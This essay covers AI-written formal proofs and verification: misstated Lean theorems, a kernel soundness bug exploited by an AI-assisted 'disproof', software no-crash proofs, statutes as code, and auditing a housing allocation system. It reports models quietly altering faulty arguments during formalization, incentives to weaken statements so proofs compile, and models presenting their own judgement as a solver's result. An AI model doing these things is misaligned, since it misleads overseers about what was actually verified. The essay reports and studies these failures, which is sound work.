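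$$\forall\,a,b,c,n\in\mathbb{N}:\quad n\ge 3\;\Rightarrow\;a^n+b^n\neq c^n$$

This statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still looks right, and Lean accepts it as well-formed.

If a misstatement makes a claim false, the failure to prove it will probably expose the mistake, but a misstatement that makes a claim easier to prove gives no such warning. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to translate a deliberately wrong step, which said that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 9 × 5 = 45). The model declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so any statement about such a number is vacuously true, and the false claim became provable.

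Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but the studies they cite support their concern. In one, an AI agent got 89.5% of graduate-level statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Rewarding a model for proofs that compile also creates an incentive to weaken the statement, which is usually much easier than finding a bug in the kernel.

About 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems (13%) have Lean code that doesn't state the paper's main result, so readers can't assume from the presence of Lean code that Lean checked the main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result. It described the files as code that goes with the papers, and some formalizations were apparently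 unfinished at release.

Even an expert can struggle to read a statement that depends on long definitions. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, the main Lean library. Human experts check Mathlib's definitions. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that affect the statement's meaning. When Xena published its post, the author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated of these definitions.

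The post calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. There is a good argument for this seemingly circular claim. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is on the list, so if a faulty definition had removed a group from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist. But the argument doesn't rule out a definition that let too much onto the list, because the theorem would then be weaker but still true and provable.

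Some researchers now report how their formal statements differ from their written ones. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) has a single author, who used AI agents to find the proofs, write the Lean code and draft the text, then personally checked the main definitions and statements. The code comes with a list of its differences from the paper. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) has 64 formally verified statements, and separate AI audits compared the Lean versions with the manuscript. Such audits are useful, but they reintroduce a learned verifier with no soundness guarantee. In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in software specifications written by language models.

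### A checked theorem with unchecked prose

Suppose the formal statement is exactly right and the kernel accepts the proof. Does this also confirm the argument in the paper? Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that it need not. They gave GPT-6 Astra a true claim with a faulty proof. The claim was that

$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for } x\ge -1$$

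and the proof factored *p* as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². That is wrong, as *x* = 0 shows: the factored version gives −1, and *p*(0) is 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. It quietly used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean was right to accept it, but anyone who took the result as confirmation of the original argument would have been misled.

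Their main target is OpenAI's machine-checked proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean theorem requires *m* + 5, so it is a weaker result. The difference arises because the two proofs estimate an infinite sum differently. The paper and the code also bound a pressure term with different formulas, neither of which is easy to derive from the other.

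Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean code of this kind shows that the theorem is correct, and they do not say that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They object that the code doesn't verify the written argument, which therefore needs ordinary peer review. They are right, but how much this matters depends on what a reader wants. The formal theorem is enough for someone who only needs to know whether solutions can blow up, but someone who wants to use the lemma with *m* + 4 derivatives in a new proof has no certificate for it.

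Translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, provably harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no program can always solve. That result covers every ambiguous text anyone could write, but people can still compare a particular lemma with its translation. When asked about that lemma, GPT-6 Astra identified the extra derivative in under four minutes.

The mismatch leaves room for rationalization. A formal proof is hard to read, so most people will read the prose explanation, and they can be persuaded by a faulty one because they assume the certificate covers it. In Kim and Lee's experiment, one model solved a problem and another wrote the readable justification. Formal mathematics can split the work in the same way, except that the verifier checks the formal proof rather than the readable explanation.

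*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) tries to close this gap with a system that makes each formal proof follow the written one and looks for missing steps. Its tests used 92 propositions from the first three books of Euclid's *Elements*, whose arguments are far shorter than OpenAI's.

### When the checker is wrong

Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that language models were well suited to writing formal proofs because a small, verified checker would make it "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof accepted. Lean's kernel, which was small but not yet verified, accepted an invalid proof within eight months.

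The Collatz conjecture says that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with AI assistance, that contained no gaps and passed the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the same trick could have "proved" any statement. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

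de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traced the problem to the way the kernel handled *nested inductive types*, such as a tree in which each branch holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel rewrites these types in a simpler form before checking them. Some parts of the definition could disappear in the rewriting, so the kernel never checked them, and the disproof hid an invalid expression in one of those parts. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the expression, but the disproof bypassed it and sent the definition straight to the kernel.

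The disproof also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. Nanoda inspected the part that the official kernel missed, but the version in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug that let the hidden expression through. Nanoda's developers had already fixed that bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the bug report.

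Independent checkers are good protection against accidents. If two of them each accepted one invalid proof in a thousand, and their faults were unrelated, only one in a million would get past both. But that calculation doesn't hold if an author searches for a proof that exploits faults in both. Checkers can also share faults. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design.

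Lawrence Paulson, who helped to create the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Independent checking requires carrying a full record of each proof, which he compared to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. He proposed a smaller kernel that assumes very little, with features such as nested types built outside it.

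Two days later, de Moura's postmortem offered some evidence against the first part of this argument. A researcher at OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in security to look for other errors in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every error the system found. Because these errors came from a deliberate search, they show what a second checker can do, but not how often one has been needed. They also don't weaken the case for a smaller kernel.

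A bug outside the kernel can also mislead people. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) showed Lean displaying blue check marks beside a nonsensical proof a few lines long. The bug was in a function that extracts substrings, and Ilunga's team found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The check marks are enough for someone writing an honest proof, but a suspicious reader should export the proof and check it with the kernel alone.

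By October, Lean came with four additional kernels and a single command to run them all. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, assuming that a standard version of set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under the supervision of the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The official kernel, which had just turned out to have bugs, checked the proof. This apparent circularity would do harm only if the proof exploited an unknown bug in the official kernel and con-leche also contained an error of its own. To guard against bugs in the software that runs con-leche, Breitner had AI translate it into another programming language and verified the translation.

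Mathematicians soon used con-leche to check an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. That is reassuring about the agents observed so far, but the purpose of a sound checker is to let people verify a proof without relying on the good behavior of the agent that wrote it.

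### What one software proof guarantees

Programs are already formal objects, so people can prove theorems about them too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

Programmers had been testing these libraries by *fuzzing*: a small test program feeds a library enormous numbers of generated inputs, and the programmers see whether it crashes. Fuzzing can find bugs but can't show that none remain, because there are about 10²⁴¹ different inputs of just 100 bytes. The project turned 239 of these test programs into formal claims. If *P* is one of the test programs in compiled form, the claim is

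$$\text{for every input } x \text{ under 64 MB},\quad P(x)\ \text{exits normally}$$

"Exits normally" means the program doesn't crash, misuse memory or violate any condition its programmers wrote into the code. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the claim applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory. The kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked the proofs.

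This is a strong guarantee about a narrow property. An image-loading library could return a black rectangle for every file and still satisfy it. The proof also doesn't cover functions that the test program never calls, programs that use the library in several threads, or the same library compiled for another kind of processor. If Claude had to repair a bug first, the theorem applies to the repaired code, so users who haven't installed the repair don't benefit.

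This property is a good choice because the test programs existed before the proofs, so Claude couldn't pick a convenient definition of safety. "Doesn't crash" is also much quicker to read than a full description of what a picture library should do.

Full descriptions are possible when someone has already written a precise standard. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the project proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, meets its published specification. It also reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one that let data overflow its allotted memory in a widely used library for reading XML files.

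If an AI model writes a simplified version of a program in Lean and proves theorems about that version, the theorems may not apply to the original program. Proofs about the compiled program avoid this problem. In one test that Tolmach and Klaus describe, researchers asked Claude to model the coordination software in Etcd, a database. Claude returned essentially the textbook algorithm, which passed every check but reflected little of Etcd's code. Across leading models, such specifications scored close to 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real program.

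RISC-V is simpler to model than x86, the architecture used in most servers and many personal computers. A week after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program on x86. The security firms involved believe it is the first such proof published.

### The falling cost of proof

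The largest formal proofs used to be major achievements for the teams that wrote them. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives figures for three of these proofs, and the table lists them alongside two projects from 2026.

| Project | Completed | Time or labor | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, a compiler for the C language | 2005 | 3 person-years | 42,000 |
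| seL4, the core of an operating system | 2009 | 20 person-years | 200,000 |
| Feit–Thompson theorem in group theory | 2012 | 6 years | 150,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2026 | 11 days | 13 million |
| 123 software libraries | 2026 | a few weeks | 180 million |

The last figure, from *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), is 900 times the figure for seL4, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that about 8,700 lines of C do exactly what their specification requires for every input, and much of the labor went into writing that specification. The 2026 project shows mainly that certain programs don't crash. Its speed is good evidence that writing proofs now takes little effort, but weak evidence of how much effort it takes to decide what to prove.

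Fermat's Last Theorem is a fairer comparison, because people had already started on the same task. Buzzard launched a community project in 2024 to formalize the proof, and mathematicians expected it to take years. Dozens of Claude agents formalized it with only occasional instructions from a researcher, such as which theorem to finish next. Anthropic reports that the agents wrote about six billion tokens (word fragments). It also reports that about 7% of the substantive code in the final proof came from failed early attempts.

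Individuals can now carry out smaller projects. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how mathematicians can verify their own papers with a subscription to a leading model. In three days, Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes.

Running the checks has become harder as the proofs have grown. When Anthropic sent Buzzard the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory. He would not comment on the result until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion. De Moura warns that the current way of running independent checkers won't work at that size, so the proofs that people are least able to read may also be the hardest to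 check independently.

Tau Ceti passed 3 million lines in mid-October and had reached 6.5 million in the version that *Lean Census* (2026) analyzed in November. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. One reason to take the warning seriously is that a wrong definition changes the meaning of every later theorem that uses it, whereas a clumsy proof affects nobody once the kernel has accepted it.

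### What remains to trust

With a certificate, people don't need to trust the argument, but they still have to trust the statement, its definitions and the checker. Trusting the checker instead of the argument is usually worthwhile, because experts can examine one kernel and then use it for every proof. The two multipliers that certified the nurse's schedule require even less trust, since anyone can check them by hand.

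How much readers gain by checking a theorem's statement instead of its proof varies a great deal. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and comparator confirmed that Claude had proved the version already in Mathlib, so readers can ignore the 13 million lines of proof and study that line. For the classification of finite simple groups, they must check 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions in a subject that few people know well. That is still much less than the original proof, which fills thousands of journal pages, but it requires a team of specialists.

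*Lean Census* reports that proofs in AI-generated libraries are typically two to three times as long as those in human-written ones, while statements are only about 40% longer. This is somewhat encouraging, because most of the extra text is in the proofs, which nobody has to read.

An auditor also has to look for assumptions missing from the headline claim. The Ethereum Foundation examined a claim that SP1, software for proving cryptographically that a program ran correctly, was formally verified. As one would expect, the proofs depended on Lean's kernel working and on a correct translation of the official description of RISC-V. They also depended on the system handling memory consistently and on sound links between its separately verified parts, and an attacker could exploit a mistake in either of these.

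Auditing the statement is easier than auditing the argument when the statement is short, uses definitions that many people have tested, and comes from someone other than the prover. It can be harder when the prover wrote the definitions or when nobody can say precisely what they want. In those cases a certificate may move the rationalization from the argument into the specification, where a reader who has just seen a successful machine check is less likely to look for it.

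Even a perfect certificate may leave people without an explanation. Friedman believes theorems that Lean has checked but considers that belief "basically an appeal to authority". He thinks mathematicians build understanding by doubting a claim and testing it against their own intuitions, and that they skip this work when a machine checks the proof for them. Anthropic also says that a formal proof shouldn't replace an exposition that people can understand.

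Writing that exposition can be a separate project. For *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026), an AI system received only the theorem statements and produced complete Lean proofs. The human authors wrote the paper without AI and warn that its argument may not resemble the AI system's. Having a verified proof probably makes it easier to look for a better explanation, because nobody has to worry that the result is false.

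Understanding a proof also helps people go beyond the exact statement it proves. For example, a software library's certificate that covers only inputs under 64 MB does not apply to a 65 MB file. Someone who understood the proof might see at once that the limit makes no difference, or that it is the only thing preventing a crash, while someone with only the certificate would need a new one covering the larger file.

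## How much of a real decision can be checked

A certificate proves one exact statement, but most decisions rest on several claims of different kinds. Suppose 200 households apply for a city's 50 empty flats, and the housing office asks an AI system to choose among them. The system works out who is eligible under the city's rules and takes facts such as income and family size from official records. It forecasts each household's risk of becoming homeless within a year if it gets no flat. Then it converts the facts and forecasts into points, using weights that set how much each one counts, and picks the 50 eligible households with the highest totals.

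| Part of the decision | How someone could check it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility rules | Write the rules as a program and run it on every application | Whether the program matches the law, and how to apply vague terms |
| Recorded facts | Compare them with official registers, and show applicants their own files | Errors in the registers, and facts that nobody recorded |
| Ranking | Recalculate the points | Nothing, given the facts, forecasts and weights |
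| Forecasts | Compare earlier forecasts with what happened | Whether the forecast for this household is right |
| Weights | Confirm that the council set them in advance | Whether they are the right weights |

The ranking is the easiest part to check. If the lowest successful total is 61 points, an auditor recalculates the totals and confirms that 50 eligible households have at least 61 and the rest have fewer.

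The facts need more careful checking because applicants have more reason to report some errors than others. A household that sees its file will complain if it lost points because the office missed a child, but may stay quiet if it gained points for a child who moved out last year. The office could therefore check the 50 successful files against the registers itself and send the other households their files to inspect. Neither check would find domestic violence that the victim never reported.

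### Proving that the office followed its own rule

Applicants can't do the auditor's work themselves, because other households' files contain medical and financial details. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed a cryptographic solution. In the housing example it would work like this:

1. Before applications open, the office publishes a commitment to its selection program. Like the fingerprints in the spot-check protocol, it prevents later substitutions, and a random number mixed into it keeps the program secret.
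2. The office publishes a commitment to each household's file and gives that household what it needs to confirm that the file is accurate.
3. After the selection, the office publishes a *zero-knowledge proof*. This convinces readers that the program, run on the files, produced the announced results, and it reveals nothing else about either.

If the office breaks ties by lottery, it also has to show that it didn't keep drawing until it liked the result. It can do this by committing to a secret number in advance and combining it with a number that someone draws in public later. Kroll and colleagues discuss the US lottery for immigrant visas as a case where this would help.

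They use the term *procedural regularity* for what these tools establish, which is that the office fixed its rule in advance and applied it to everyone. A rule that gives ten extra points to the mayor's relatives would also meet this standard. To exclude such a rule, an overseer has to read the program, or the office has to prove something more about it, such as that the result doesn't depend on applicants' names.

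### Statutes written as code

The eligibility rules come from a statute, so the office needs a program that matches it. *Catala* (2021), by Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko, introduces a programming language for this purpose. Each passage of code corresponds to one paragraph of the law, so a lawyer and a programmer can compare the two side by side.

Statutes usually state a general rule and then add exceptions, and Catala programs have the same structure. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) describes how a program chooses between the rule and its exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, the program uses it. If none applies, the program uses the general rule when that rule's own condition holds, and otherwise returns an empty result, which signals a gap in the law. If two exceptions apply, it reports a conflict.

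Suppose the income limit for a flat is $30,000, but $36,000 for disabled people and $40,000 for people leaving foster care. A disabled care leaver who earns $38,000 falls under both exceptions. Unless the statute gives one exception priority, the program reports a conflict, and a legislature or court has to decide which limit applies. An AI system writing a persuasive letter could cite whichever limit supported its conclusion.

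Coding a statute can also expose errors in older software. When the Catala team translated France's family benefits law, it found a bug in the official program that calculates them. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that the Catala version later matched the official benefits simulator, and that the comparison showed another program, OpenFisca, had left out a rule. For French income tax, researchers built a system called Mlang and validated it against the tax authority's tests for each year from 2018 to 2021. Such agreement is good evidence if different teams interpreted the law separately, but it can't reveal a clause they misread in the same way.

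### How often language models mistranslate rules

Writing legal code by hand is expensive. Direct File, a free tax-filing system built by the US tax agency, took more than two years and $16 million. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had language models translate 26 tax forms and their instructions into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, with one function for each box on a form. They compared the results with sample returns from human-written tax software, and the models rewrote any function that gave a wrong value. The final test used returns that accountants had prepared separately.

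With GPT-6, the finished program got every test return right. The same model got 66% right when it filled in the returns directly with web searches. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 85% with the new method and 95% with an ordinary debugging method, so the gain from the new method depends on the model.

A perfect test score doesn't rule out mistakes, because the test returns exercised only about 73% of the branches in the calculations. Han and colleagues therefore took a random sample of 50 boxes and tried to prove that Opus 5.5's code would agree with the human-written code on every input. They succeeded for 43. For each of the other seven, they found an input on which the two versions disagreed. Opus's code was wrong in six of these cases, and the human-written code was wrong in the seventh, where it gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

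Six errors in 50 is a higher rate than on the test returns, where Opus got about 2% of boxes wrong. The sample is small, but the rates probably differ because ordinary returns rarely contain the inputs that trigger the errors.

Tax forms are also a favorable case, which is why Han and colleagues chose them. Officials have already done much of the interpretation by turning the statute into step-by-step instructions for ordinary taxpayers. The statutes themselves are harder for models. Heydari and Leowald cite a test on French tax law in which 88.8% of GPT-4.1's Catala code had valid syntax, but valid syntax doesn't show that the code calculated the right tax. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, which covers experiments with US food and medical benefits, reports that models convert policies into code better when the logic is simple.

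In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested translations of 227 traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law. Because they had no correct versions to compare against, they had a model translate each rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. A solver checked whether the two formulas were equivalent. Between 45% and 67% of rules passed at first, depending on the model and the area of law, and 79% to 95% passed after automatic repair.

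A rule can pass this check even if its translation is wrong. If the model drops a condition in the first translation, the condition will also be missing from the English version and the second formula. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate language model to estimate that about 16% of passing rules had changed in meaning, but they warn that it is unreliable at detecting such changes in legal text. With Claude Opus 4.6, 128 of 150 traffic law rules passed after repair, and about 116 of those (77% of all 150) also showed no change in meaning.

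The most persistent failures involved nested conditions, exceptions, missing vocabulary and thresholds that depend on another value. Housing rules often have such thresholds, for example an income limit that rises with family size.

In *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) report similar trouble with European data-protection law. Models did well when a rule listed explicit conditions, but badly with absolute rights, narrow exceptions and duties that people breach by doing nothing. Most of these errors came from the model's choice of what to represent, so a test of logical consistency would miss them.

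Human reviewers miss errors too. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), three of four translated rules were wrong despite passing human review. The code for one rule measured the distance between a satellite and the International Space Station along the Earth's surface, ignoring altitude. The model that translated the rules dated from January 2024. Newer models translate better, but better translations may make reviewers less careful.

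Reviewers do better when they can see what a rule does. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) presents a tool that works out which requests a computer-access policy allows and describes them in readable form. In a user study, the tool raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a policy change. A housing office could similarly list the kinds of household that would gain or lose eligibility under a new rule. Council members could judge that list without reading code, which would help to close the specification gap.

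### Standards that people apply differently

Legislators leave some rules vague on purpose. A housing law might give priority to people who can't reasonably stay where they are. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that words such as "reasonable" and "fair" let courts decide case by case, and that nobody can break them down into well-defined factors.

A legal rule can be clear in some cases and unclear in others. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a ban on vehicles in a park, which clearly covers cars but might or might not cover bicycles. Heydari and Leowald propose that software should prove the result where a rule is clear. Where it is unclear, the software should check that the argument addresses every factor the law requires and that each step follows from the last. A system could still pass this check while favoring a particular result,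 by mentioning every factor and choosing weights that lead to that result.

They also expect precedent to reduce the vague area. Suppose a court has held that a moped counts as a vehicle because its speed endangers pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. That ruling settles the case of a motor scooter used the same way, but not the case of an ambulance, because no court has weighed emergencies against danger.

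*SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) takes a different approach to vague policies by dividing each one into narrow questions. Small language models answer the questions, and ordinary code combines the answers. To decide whether it is reasonable for a woman to stay in her flat, the housing office might ask whether she has a doctor's letter and whether the letter says that she can't climb the stairs. A reviewer can then see which answer decided the case. This approach covers policies that no logic solver accepts, but it gives up formal guarantees, and somebody still has to decide whether the questions capture what "reasonable" means.

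Disagreement among experts gives some idea of how much a vague standard leaves to their judgment. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared judges who applied the same asylum law in the same US courts. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Either judge could presumably have written an opinion that cited true facts and the correct legal test.

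Contracts leave gaps as well. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) re-examined a dataset of statements that readers had marked as supported or contradicted by real confidentiality agreements. The text did not strictly settle 89 of the statements, roughly a fifth of those they examined. For example, one agreement lets a company use information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". That rules out purposes the agreement doesn't state only if the agreement states why the information was disclosed. Two annotators judging what strictly follows from the text agreed only 81% of the time.

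Wang and colleagues also found that models sometimes presented their own judgement as the result of a formal check. When told to classify statements by running a logic solver, all five models sometimes skipped the solver and gave answers that differed from the solver's. An overseer should therefore run the solver independently instead of accepting a model's report of the result.

Nobody seems to have measured how much of public decision-making in general can be checked. The closest figure is for AI agents. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that fixed checks could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements in three benchmarks, mostly through simple measures such as asking a user to confirm an action. These requirements concern what software may do, so we can infer little from the figure about decisions such as who should get a flat.

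The housing office could measure how much of its decision is checkable by counting outcomes rather than rules, because one vague rule can decide more cases than ten exact ones. Suppose 40 households are clearly ineligible. Another 30 would get a flat under any weights and forecasts that the council considers reasonable, and 70 would not get one under any of them. The checkable parts of the decision settle those 140 outcomes. The remaining 60 households are competing for 20 flats, and who gets them depends on contestable judgements. Others can check this count once the council has stated which weights and forecasts it considers reasonable.

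### Forecasts

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the office used the forecasting model it announced, but not that the forecasts are right. To check the forecasts, the office needs to know what happened to earlier applicants, and having few cases makes this difficult. Suppose the model gave each of 50 households a 20% chance of becoming homeless within a year, and 15 of them did. If the forecasts were right and the cases were independent, 15 or more would still become homeless about 6% of the time. If 150 out of 500 households with the same forecast became homeless, we could practically rule out chance.

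The office also can't observe the outcomes that matter most. The system forecasts what will happen to a household without a flat, but the households with the highest forecast risk usually get one. If the system exaggerated a family's risk and the family got a flat, nobody will find out. A lottery among borderline households would provide some of the missing evidence, because the office could follow similar households with and without flats.

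Openness about a model doesn't necessarily settle whether it works well. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* discusses the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to forecast which reported children are at risk of mistreatment. The county published much of its data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations. The tool's designers reported that it reduced racial bias, and one evaluation found no significant bias. Other researchers argued that the predictions did contain racial disparities, and that these were smaller in practice only because staff distrusted the tool. Anyone outside this technical debate has to decide which experts to believe.

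### Choosing the weights

Suppose one household has three children and has waited two years, and another has one child and has waited seven. Each child is worth 10 points. If each year of waiting is worth 3 points, the first household leads by 36 to 31, but if it is worth 5, the second leads by 45 to 40. The order changes at 4 points per year, and the council cannot prove whether a fair value is above or below that.

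The council can at least fix the weights before anyone sees the applications. It can also ask how many of the 50 successful households would change under different weights. The choice of weights matters less if only two would change than if 20 would.

Council members who disagree might vote, and a computer can help to justify the result. Cailloux and Endriss (2016), in *Arguing about Voting Rules*, and Boixel and Endriss (2020), in *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, developed methods for deriving an election result from *axioms*, or general principles about voting. Here is a simple case. Three members rank what the points should emphasize:

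- Member 1: children, waiting time, medical need
- Member 2: medical need, waiting time, children
- Member 3: children, waiting time, medical need

Suppose they accept three principles. A single voter gets their first choice. If voters split evenly between the two options in every pair, all the options tie. If two groups voting separately would choose some of the same options, the combined group chooses exactly the options that both would choose.

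Members 1 and 2 have opposite rankings, so all three options tie between them. Member 3, as a group of one, would choose children. Children is the only option that both groups would choose, so it wins. Anyone who accepts the principles can check this argument and has to accept the result, without knowing what voting rule the council used.

However, different principles can justify different results from the same votes. Suppose three members rank children first, waiting time second and medical need last, while two rank waiting time first, medical need second and children last. If an option that a majority ranks first must win, children wins. But Peyton Young proved in 1974 that the three principles above, together with one that treats all options alike, always lead to the Borda count. With three options, this gives 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place, so waiting time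 wins by 7 points to 6. Both justifications are valid, so a system that can choose the principles after seeing the votes can decide which of these two options wins.

### What it costs to refuse advice

If the office accepts only what it can verify, it will reject some good advice. Suppose the system makes 100 recommendations to depart from the points list, all based on forecasts that nobody can check. Ninety are right, and each prevents 6 months of homelessness. Ten are wrong, and each causes 12 extra months. By refusing all 100, the office loses 540 months of benefit to avoid 120 months of harm.

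More generally, let *p* be the share of recommendations that are right, *G* the gain from a right one and *H* the harm from a wrong one, both compared with what the office would otherwise have done. Refusing everything is better only if

$$(1-p)H>pG,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{H}{G+H}$$

With a gain of 6 months and a harm of 12, the system has to be right at least two-thirds of the time to be worth following. If a wrong recommendation causes 60 months of homelessness, it has to be right 91% of the time, so a system that is right 90% of the time falls just short.

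Usually the system can prove some of its good advice. Let *c* be the share of right recommendations that pass a check, *s* the share of wrong ones that pass, and *K* the cost of checking each recommendation, including delay. Requiring proof is better than accepting everything if

$$\underbrace{(1-p)(1-s)H}_{\text{harm avoided}}>\underbrace{p(1-c)G}_{\text{good advice refused}}+K$$

The table gives the total months of homelessness for 100 recommendations, assuming that 5% of wrong recommendations pass the check and that the burden of each check is equivalent to half a month of homelessness.

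| Situation | Value lost, including checking | Harm avoided | Require proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% right, 60% of good advice provable, 12 months' harm per error | 266 | 114 | No |
| As in the first row, but 60 months' harm per error | 266 | 570 | Yes |
| As in the first row, but only 60% right | 194 | 456 | Yes |
| As in the first row, but 90% of good advice provable | 104 | 114 | Yes, barely |

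These figures are invented, but they show why no general answer is possible. The result depends on how often the system is right, how much harm its errors do compared with the benefit of its successes, how much of its good advice it can prove, and how long checking takes. If each check took a full month, the value lost in the last row would rise to 154 and the office would do better without the requirement.

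The office will probably find *p* and *H* the hardest to estimate. A record of 90% accuracy is a poor guide if the system could be accurate on routine cases and misleading on important ones. Errors on important cases would do far more harm than past errors did, so this possibility strengthens the case for requiring proof.

Strict rules can also block ordinary work. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used a language model to turn a policy for medical records into code that stops an AI agent from breaking the policy. The code covered more of the policy's 88 rules than the 23 that earlier researchers had coded by hand. When Mondl and colleagues applied the code to recordings of agents doing ordinary tasks, it blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to send new data to the records system.

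The test measured coverage of the policy, not whether agents could still do their jobs, so it doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were legitimate. Two of the most common violations were failing to restate the patient's details and failing to get confirmation, which better-instructed agents might have avoided. But few hospitals would keep a safeguard that blocked nearly every update. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers respond to overly restrictive policies by disabling protections entirely.

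A less visible problem is that an organization may change its goals to fit what it can check. The housing office can verify years on the waiting list from a register, but it can't verify the risk of homelessness that way. If auditors criticize every decision that relies on forecasts, the office may start ranking households by waiting time alone. Auditors could then verify every allocation, but families in immediate danger would wait longer. An auditor who checked only compliance with the new rule would see an improvement.

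### Testing the system or justifying it as a whole

Some researchers would regulate how institutions use AI systems without requiring proof of each decision. In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) compare an AI system to a surgeon, whom hospitals trust because of training, examinations, monitoring and the threat of losing a license. They propose that authorities approve a system for a particular use only if it meets all six of these conditions: the use has clear limits, someone independent can check the outputs, somebody monitors results after release, a named party is responsible, people can appeal, and the authority has a plan for withdrawing approval.

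This approach can handle forecasts, which case-by-case proof can't. The city could approve the system to forecast homelessness among adult applicants in its own area, compare the forecasts with outcomes every year, and withdraw approval if the error rate exceeded a limit set in advance. The system wouldn't have to prove that a particular family was at risk. The office could also use the annual results to estimate *p*, which it needs to decide how much unproved advice to accept.

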